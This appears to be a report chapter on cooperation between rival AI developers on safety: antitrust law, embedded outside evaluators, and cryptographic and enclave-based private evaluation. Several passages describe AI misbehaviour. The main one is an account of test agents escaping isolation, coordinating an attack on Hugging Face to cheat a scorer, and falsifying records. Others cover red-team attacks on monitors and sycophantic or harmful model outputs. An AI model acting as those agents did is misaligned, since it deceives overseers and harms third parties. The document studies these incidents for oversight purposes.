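Companies can also face an antitrust complaint for limiting who may join a safety project. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let selected partners search critical infrastructure for security flaws using Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The partners share technical information and good practice. The AI Central newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the competition policy publication ProMarket argued in April that the project could violate Section 1. ProMarket added that AI firms had previously exaggerated security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

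The objection seems weak if Anthropic alone chose the partners. A company is usually free to decide whom to supply, and Anthropic had good reason to be careful, since Mythos could have helped attackers find the same flaws. The objection would be stronger if competing partners had helped decide whom to leave out. A security company without Mythos could then say that its competitors had kept a valuable tool from it. Here too, if an outsider applied a published entry standard, it would be easier to tell caution from favouritism.

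### What companies can do without an exemption

The Justice Department's business review procedure lets companies describe a plan and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that these often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw.

This objection is less serious for an exchange run by a third party. A clearing house needs approval only once, for its rules, and its members could then send each other any number of warnings. The department set a good precedent in October 2014, when it said in a letter that it would not challenge a plan by the security company CyberPoint to run a platform on which businesses could share reports of cyberattacks. The Forum could ask for a similar letter covering jailbreaks and other technical findings. The letter would not stop private lawsuits,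 however, and the department could change its mind later.

A formal agreement also makes it easier to use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the agencies, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only the actual damage, instead of three times as much. Just Security argues that researchers often need to talk before anyone can draw up a contract, but a clearing house's members would already have signed one when they joined. The Act would not help with agreements to delay, because it excludes agreements that restrict output.

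The agencies also issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included a safety zone for firms that together held no more than 20 percent of a market, a share the Forum's members almost certainly exceed. Another safety zone covered joint research if at least three other independent groups were doing comparable work, and the Forum's members might have qualified for it.

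Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, voted against withdrawing the guidelines. AI Central quotes his later complaint that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May. RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other organizations asked the agencies to address AI security. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have published it by the end of November.

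### The dispute over an exemption

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI developers to coordinate on slowing down. He wanted the government to mediate these discussions or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported federal safety rules but replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

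They may disagree less than it seems. Amodei first proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. No company needs a waiver for that. He wanted government help for later steps, such as common limits on training, which would require an agreement between rivals.

Antitrust officials reacted coolly. Mondaq collects four of their statements:

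- Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large firms might use both to keep out smaller competitors.
- Lina Khan, his predecessor, said that existing laws already cover dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI.
- Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that current law leaves room for safety cooperation, and offered to meet any developer with a concern.
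- Jonathan Kanter, a former head of that division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

Kanter is probably right about jailbreaks, but his argument doesn't settle whether companies may agree to slow down. Woodward's offer is useful, though a company can't rely on a meeting with the Justice Department if a customer sues.

On September 18 four subscribers to AI services brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. Much of their evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day his essay appeared. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*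 that the plaintiffs don't object if each company slows down on its own. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but even a weak case can be expensive to defend.

The White House has since encouraged some of the same companies to cooperate. In the accord they signed on September 29, they agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The president's approval doesn't exempt them from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices and gone along with it.

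Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption before Amodei wrote his essay. They submitted it on July 13 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, July 13, 2026). The amendment covers six kinds of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, and theft or distillation by hostile countries. It could therefore cover a model that has learned to deceive its testers, which the 2015 cyber law does not.

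The amendment would let companies exchange information or assistance to reduce these risks. They could also coordinate delays in training or releasing a model if they first told the attorney general in writing what the risk was and what they planned to restrict, but they would not have to wait for approval. A company that received information would have to use it for security and take reasonable steps to limit its use for anything else. The Forum's limits on how members may use shared findings could help members meet this condition.

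Companies would also have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security. Customers could therefore still sue despite the exemption, and a company might have to hand over its internal messages before it could win. A clearing house could help by recording what members exchanged and why.

Under the amendment, the exemption for exchanging information does not permit price fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost data. The amendment does not repeat this limit for agreed delays. The requirement that companies act only for security should still rule out a delay meant to raise prices, but it would be simple to apply the limit to delays as well. The amendment also exempts the companies' notices from disclosure, which protects sensitive details about models but means customers might not find out that companies had agreed to delay a product.

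On July 23 the senators and two House members introduced a similar proposal as a separate bill. It would let the Justice Department ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the risks, even if the companies had acted in good faith. These details come from a Just Security article that strongly supports the bill. The article's writers belong to an institute that advised the sponsors on it.

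*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, though the word "sought" in the title suggests that they did not keep it. In October AI companies were still asking Congress and regulators for an exemption, which *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes as broad. No exemption appears to have become law by the start of December. If Congress doesn't pass one before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

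The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents the views of unnamed antitrust experts on coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance on what companies may do. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and gives no count of the answers, so this is not a reliable survey of expert opinion.

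Guidance would probably be enough for most exchanges of jailbreaks, because the legal risk is already small and companies mainly want reassurance. It would help much less with agreed delays. The agencies can promise not to sue, but they can't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing, and courts don't have to follow the guidance. The case for an exemption is therefore strongest for agreed delays, although they also carry the greatest danger of abuse.

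### European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and also "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown notes that an exchange of information can be enough. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, the age and detail of the data matter, much as they do in American courts. The Commission suggests that firms give sensitive data to an independent trustee or to a small team that keeps the data from colleagues who make commercial decisions.

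Using an intermediary does not guarantee that an exchange is lawful in Europe either. In February 2026 the British competition authority, which enforces similar rules, began investigating whether large hotel chains had exchanged information through a shared data provider.

European law allows some agreements that restrict competition, if they bring benefits that consumers share and go no further than necessary. AI developers could argue that a short delay meets this test because it prevents serious harm, but they would have to prove it. An American exemption would not protect them from the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

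## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An outside evaluator who works inside several AI companies may be the first to notice that two of them have the same safety problem. But the evaluator usually can't tell either company about the other, because each grants access on condition that its confidential information isn't shared. Rivals therefore learn from evaluators mostly through published reports, which the evaluated company can redact. Companies may also benefit from the skills an evaluator brings from one to the next.

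### When two rivals tested each other

Companies can also test each other directly. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on August 27. They mainly tested what the models tend to do when given the chance to misbehave. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the filters wouldn't interfere with the tests.

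*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A version of Claude played the user in thousands of simulated conversations and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and Claude also scored the results. In most tests, o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, which were especially common with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the model encouraged a user's apparent delusions.

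OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They followed a developer's instructions better than the other models tested when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

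Neither company's tests were equally hard for both sets of models. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed prompts that people had discovered by attacking OpenAI's models, which makes Claude's good result less impressive. Anthropic had likewise built some of its scenarios around Claude's known faults. But Anthropic's test software made OpenAI's models use tools in an unfamiliar way, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6 percent of conversations. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

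The results also came late. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before Anthropic published its findings on older models. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched research priorities it already had. Anthropic seems to have learned at least as much about its own tests as about the models. It expects such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take a lot of organizing. It suggests companies could reach more developers by publishing their tests.

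It can also be awkward for rivals to evaluate each other. Earlier that August, Anthropic had blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. Mutual testing also requires more evaluations. If six developers all tested each other, they would need 30 evaluations, whereas a single outsider would need only six. Anthropic and OpenAI had some outside help, since Bowman and colleagues thank Marius Hobbhahn of the independent evaluator Apollo Research for helping to arrange the exercise.

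### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

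METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let it investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. The team also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but it couldn't run the main model involved in the attack or search OpenAI's systems itself.

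The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. The investigators did not examine how training had produced this behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI asked them to add a question about whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had an interest in this question, since a faulty test would relieve it of some of the blame, but the evidence supported the idea. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets could not be broken into in the way the instructions required, and agents given those targets had more reason to cheat.

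The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. When they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler and broader search. They then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had sent them, and estimated from this that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. They revised their report substantially as a result, so two days of access would have produced a much weaker one.

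The evaluators still couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had lied.

METR published the report on August 26. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether the redactions removed anything important. One redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

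Other developers could learn several things to check from the report:

- whether agents that should be isolated can find each other
- whether their tests include tasks that are impossible to complete honestly
- whether agents can falsify the records that investigators would later rely on, as agents did on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts.

But they couldn't learn whether their own training methods might produce the same behaviour. A rival that trains its models in a similar way would probably find this more useful than anything else in the report, but it is also what OpenAI has most reason to keep secret. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to look for the causes of such incidents in particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

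### What an evaluator can bring from one company to another

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to check a developer's safety claims and protect against blind spots. An evaluator that does this is a certifier, and its agreement with one company does not require it to warn other companies.

One outside evaluator can study the same risk at several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and none of them had to give competitors access. The assessment covered the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions.

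An evaluator can also reuse an idea without revealing the source. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. In October employees of METR and Redwood spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR says they found new weaknesses both times. METR can't necessarily tell OpenAI that a trick fooled Anthropic's monitor, but it may be able to try a similar trick on OpenAI's. If the trick works, OpenAI learns about a flaw in its own system and doesn't have to decide whether to believe a rival's warning.

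This kind of sharing is slow. A flaw that METR found at Anthropic in March might have gone unfixed at OpenAI until the October visit, whereas a member of the Frontier Model Forum could have sent a warning the same day. Sharing through an evaluator also works only for flaws that the evaluator can look for at the next company, and only if the evaluator's agreement with the first company allows it to reuse what it learned.

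### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in, and the company said the evaluators should have "editorial independence". But the Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

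Anthropic's first choice of evaluator also raised doubts about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

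Later in October Anthropic reached a much stronger agreement with METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, also based on Reuters reporting, describes three tiers of access:

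| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

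OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16:

- **Apollo Research** will send a team of six for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of some of OpenAI's safety tests.
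- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these projects but argues that they give evaluators far less than the employee-level access Altman promised. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. These are fair criticisms, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. Still, Apollo is allowed to publish unfavourable findings and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Its work is due to last into 2027, so it is too early to know how much OpenAI will redact.

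A rival that reads such a report also needs to know how much the evaluator could have missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems at level 1 to continuous checking at level 4, which should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The Hugging Face investigation probably belongs near the bottom of the scale, because it lasted six days and the investigators relied on data that OpenAI had selected. METR's current access at Anthropic might support a higher level, although a company determined to deceive six visitors probably still could.

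Common levels would also help if different evaluators worked at different companies. If Apollo found no sign of sabotage at one developer and METR found some at another, the second developer might be more dangerous, or METR might have had better access.

### Confidentiality between clients

The companies worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a rival. According to The Indian Express, the measures under discussion include having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A ban on individual evaluators would still let METR send separate teams to Anthropic and OpenAI, but if those teams couldn't share their findings, METR's staff might not realize that both teams had found the same flaw.

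Anonymity offers little protection here, because an evaluator has even fewer clients than the Forum has members. If METR had embedded teams at only two companies and warned one of them about a problem it had seen "elsewhere", the recipient could easily guess the source. An evaluator could also hint at one client's problem by suddenly asking another to check for an unusual flaw.

Clients could agree in advance on what their evaluator may share. For example, each could let it warn the others about any way it finds to fool a monitoring system, once the company where it found the flaw has had 30 days to fix it. The evaluator would describe the flaw but not the training methods or the model's name. It could then send warnings that the company itself might have withheld. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced such a rule. For some tests, companies may be able to avoid the problem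 by using methods that hide each side's secrets from the other.

An evaluator that knows several companies' weaknesses also has to protect that information from theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. Evaluators that work on a company's own laptops, as METR does at Anthropic, have less sensitive information on their own systems for attackers to steal.

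### Access that a company can withdraw

In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR says it was aware that its work might discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future, and that this influenced some judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. The admission is unusually candid, and other evaluators probably feel the same pressure.

Even an evaluator that cares only about the public good could have reason to withhold criticism. Suppose each year of access lets it publish work worth 10 to the public. At a discount factor of 0.9, its future access is worth 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90. If an especially critical passage would add 15 to the value of this year's report, the evaluator does more good by omitting it whenever publishing it would raise the chance of losing access by more than 15/90, or about 17 percentage points. The threshold is lower if other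 companies might also shut the evaluator out.

Recent experience at Anthropic is more encouraging. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, which had seen non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is only one case, and by then Anthropic had publicly promised to let evaluators in, so shutting out a well-known critic would have been embarrassing.

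A company may also have good reasons to interrupt access. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after its models caused incidents during tests, and later allowed the evaluations to resume under stricter rules. The pause was probably sensible, but it kept outsiders from examining the cybersecurity skills of new models just after the incidents.

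Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Apollo's agreement may add to the problem, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

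### When a regulator wants the evaluator's files

Evaluators can promise not to show a company's secrets to its rivals, but a private promise doesn't override a valid legal demand. In mid-October the FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds, citing Axios, that the agency also planned to send demands to third-party organizations. It does not name them, but METR would be an obvious choice because it had investigated the attack on Hugging Face and, according to Tom's Guide, was also looking into the incidents at Anthropic.

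The direct effect of such a demand might be small, because the FTC can ask the companies for the same records. But an evaluator's notes may also contain frank opinions, early suspicions that turned out to be wrong, and comparisons between companies. If lawyers expect a regulator to read these notes, they may advise a company to show the evaluator less, or try to put more material under legal privilege. METR can't see privileged material at Anthropic.

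NASA protects pilots who report safety problems by discarding their names, which it can do because it needs only the lesson from each report. Evaluators could also protect their clients by keeping very little information, but they may need evidence later. An evaluator that accuses a company of hiding a dangerous flaw may have to prove it months afterward, and it can't if it left all the evidence on the company's computers.

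Congress could instead limit how regulators may use an evaluator's files against a company that let the evaluator in voluntarily. The protection should cover only what the evaluator wrote, or companies could shield damaging records from regulators by handing them to an evaluator. A law could also give independent investigators a right to enter after a serious incident, as federal investigators have after a plane crash. Investigators would have much less reason to soften their criticism if the company could not keep them out.

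## Cryptography and secure hardware in place of a trusted party

Cryptography and secure hardware aim to give firms the answer a trusted third party would have worked out, without letting anyone see the information behind it. An evaluator that never sees a company's secrets can't leak them to a rival or be forced by a regulator to hand them over. Rivals could use these methods to count their incidents or compare lists of attackers. In 2026 outside evaluators used secure hardware to test a Google model without showing Google their questions, although they still had to trust Google more than the design intends.

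### Adding up incidents in secret

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, want to know how many serious incidents they had in total last quarter. A had 4, B had 7 and C had 2, and none wants the others to know its count. They could send their counts to a neutral custodian, as car makers send their records to MITRE. Or they could do without a custodian by using secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods for calculating a result from several parties' private data while each party keeps its data to itself.

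The simplest method uses arithmetic modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits of a sum, so that 104 becomes 4. It works like this:

1. Each developer splits its count into three shares. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count. A splits 4 into 61, 28 and 15, which add up to 104.
2. Each developer gives the first share to A, the second to B and the third to C, keeping the one meant for itself.
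3. Each developer adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the sum.
4. Anyone can add the three announced sums to get the total.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 61 | 28 | 15 | 4 |
| B's shares | 90 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| C's shares | 33 | 44 | 25 | 2 |
| Announced sum | 84 | 81 | 48 | 13 |

The announced sums add up to 213, which is 13 modulo 100, so the developers had 13 incidents in total. B has seen only one of A's shares, 28, which is consistent with any count from 0 to 99. The modulus must be larger than any plausible total, because 113 incidents would also have come out as 13.

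*N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) gives the usual definition of security for such methods, that each party learns nothing beyond its own input and output. But any member of a pool can still subtract its own number from the total, so B, which had 7, can learn that A and C had 6 between them.

If B and C collude, they can work out A's count by subtracting their own counts, 7 and 2, from the total of 13 to get 4. The two shares they hold from A, 28 and 15, don't reveal the count without the total. They add up to 43, so a missing share of 57 would mean that A had no incidents, and a missing share of 61 would mean that it had 4. No cryptographic method can prevent the subtraction, since B and C could do the same with a total from an honest custodian.

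In a pool of six, four colluding developers would learn only the sum of the other two counts. Some versions of the method let a smaller group, such as any three of the six, reconstruct the data, so the calculation can continue if a member drops out. But any three members who collude can then read everyone else's count.

A developer can also refuse to finish the calculation. If A waits until B and C have announced 81 and 48, it can work out the total and then withhold its own sum, so that B and C never learn the total.

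A related method, private set intersection, shows two parties which items appear on both of their lists and hides the rest. Two developers could use it to find customers whom both suspect of distillation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) points out that this method looks for exact or close matches, so it would not match two jailbreaks that use the same trick in different words. A dishonest developer could also list all its customers as suspects to learn which of them its rival suspects.

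### Computers whose owners can't look inside

Multi-party computation is practical for adding a few numbers but very slow for complicated calculations. Duddu and He report that running a language model with cryptographic methods takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). At 200 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take about 28 hours.

Trusted execution environments, or enclaves, are much faster. An enclave is an area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A company can therefore process secret data in somebody else's data centre, and anyone there who copies the memory will get only encrypted data.

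The company also needs to know that the machine is running the right program, and not one that sends the data to a competitor. Remote attestation gives it proof:

1. The company sends the enclave a random number, so that nobody can fool it by replaying an old answer.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key.
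3. The company checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. It also checks that the fingerprint matches the program it has approved.
4. If both are right, the company encrypts its data so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.

This leaves several parties to trust. The manufacturer vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and it writes some of the chip's software, which outsiders can't inspect. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that a cloud company would need the manufacturer's help to spy on an enclave, so users have to trust that the two won't collude. Someone competent also has to review the program, because attestation confirms only which program is running, not whether it is well written. And attackers can sometimes work out secrets from outside the enclave, for example by measuring how long a calculation takes.

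### The test questions Google couldn't see

Evaluators who test a company's private model usually send their prompts through the company's service, where the company can read them. The prompts may then end up in the training data for its next model, which could pass the test without being any safer. Evaluators could keep their prompts secret by running the model on their own computers, but companies rarely give outsiders the weights of their best models.

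In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute put both the model and the prompts in an enclave. *Double Blind Evals* says the trial used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five entries from a public biology dataset. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes the software for these tests, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial showed what security features were still missing.

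In the summer of 2026, AVERI, the non-profit behind the four assurance levels for audits, tried the method on real secrets. It tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave in Google's cloud, on an Intel processor and a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Google supplied the weights, and AVERI supplied prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts, which MLCommons had never shown to any model, covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime and self-harm. The enclave was designed to run code only after both sides had approved it. Only AVERI decrypted the model's answers, and its staff graded them.

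Each side may also want to hide some of its code, which makes that code hard for the other side to approve. Trask and colleagues' solution is to let each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list could include adding two tables of numbers, but not anything that sends data out of the enclave. AVERI could then approve code it couldn't read, knowing that the code would not copy AVERI's prompts to Google.

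MINT Research, which publishes a newsletter on AI, says that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score. Google's rivals therefore learned that the method works but learned nothing about the model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test using its own secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues say that using the enclave adds less than 5 percent to the computing required. That figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements of its chip, so the pilot doesn't confirm it. Trask and colleagues give no total cost, but say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing. The cost should fall if companies can reuse the same contracts and code.

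The pilot also fell short of the design in three ways:

- Google found it too difficult to run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and went ahead.
- Outsiders could not rebuild Google's version of the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint for themselves.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

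These weaknesses matter more because Google owned both the model and the cloud. A cloud company normally has little interest in the data that an enclave protects from it, but Google had an obvious interest in the test questions. The H100 may have been another weak point, because it doesn't keep data in its memory confidential in the way that ordinary processors with enclaves do, as Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) note in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. Somebody would probably have to tamper with the hardware to exploit this, but Google had possession of it.

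Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google could have seen them only by cheating, which would have been difficult. This still protects the prompts much better than a promise not to keep logs. Running the evaluation on another company's cloud would have protected AVERI better, but Google would then have had to trust that company's machines with its model weights.

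The model was also small and about a year old. It ran on one chip, whereas the largest models need many chips with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues plan to try such a setup next.

### What a correct calculation can miss

If A reports 0 incidents when it had 4, the three developers will get a total of 9 rather than 13, even though every step of the calculation is correct. A custodian could ask to see A's records, but with multi-party computation nobody even sees the number A entered, so lying is safer for A.

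Enclaves have a similar problem. A developer could pass the test with a specially trained, safer version of its model, so the evaluator needs a way to confirm that customers get the same model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that uses enclaves to let users check that the model they are using passed the tests. This would work only if the developer also served its customers from enclaves.

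Missing information is harder to deal with than false information. A developer can prove that one training run used no customer data, but this doesn't show that there were no other runs. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post that describes a prototype, suggests starting with a human evaluator who has wide access to the company. The evaluator decides which questions matter and sets up an automatic check for each, which might send out a single yes or no every week. The evaluator has to come back from time to time to make sure the checks still cover the company's real systems. The checks reduce how much confidential information leaves the company between visits, but people like METR's embedded team still have to look around inside the company.

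Cryptographic methods also need exact rules. They can count the incidents that score above 8, but they can't decide whether an incident deserves an 8. Shumailov and colleagues propose that a language model could make such judgments in an enclave or similar environment. The parties would agree on the model, the prompt and the permitted answers. For example, six developers could have a model read their incident reports and score the severity of each from zero to three, without any person seeing the reports.

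Shumailov and colleagues concede that this offers weaker guarantees than cryptography, because it relies on the model behaving well rather than on a mathematical proof. Duddu and He add that a model can reveal secrets in its answers even if nobody can see inside the enclave. Restricting the answer to a number from zero to three would greatly limit such leaks, but the number could still be wrong. The post on automatic auditors would let a company that the model has rated too harshly submit further evidence inside the enclave. This should help correct those ratings, but a company has no reason to appeal a rating that is too mild, which is the more dangerous mistake.

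Secret inputs also make it harder to punish a developer for lying. If the developers compute a total of 9 incidents and later learn from press reports that there were at least 13, they know that somebody lied but not whom to exclude. Each developer could lodge a sealed copy of its figures that it can't change afterwards, for an inspector to open if there is good reason for suspicion. But the developers would then need an inspector and rules about what counts as a good reason.

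A forbidden agreement is still unlawful when it is kept secret. An enclave that advised rival developers on when to release their models would carry much the same legal risk as a clearing house that gave the same advice.

### The roles that still need an organization

Of the four roles a third party can play, cryptography and secure hardware come closest to replacing the neutral custodian. They can add and compare rivals' data without creating a single store of secrets that could be stolen. But a custodian also makes the data comparable. If one developer counts every blocked attack as an incident and another counts only successful ones, their total means very little, so the developers will need someone to settle the definition before they start.

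Cryptography and secure hardware can take over part of the certifier's work. A secure enclave can prove that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular result, so readers need to trust the tester less. People still have to choose the tests, write new ones when the old ones leak, and decide what score is good enough.

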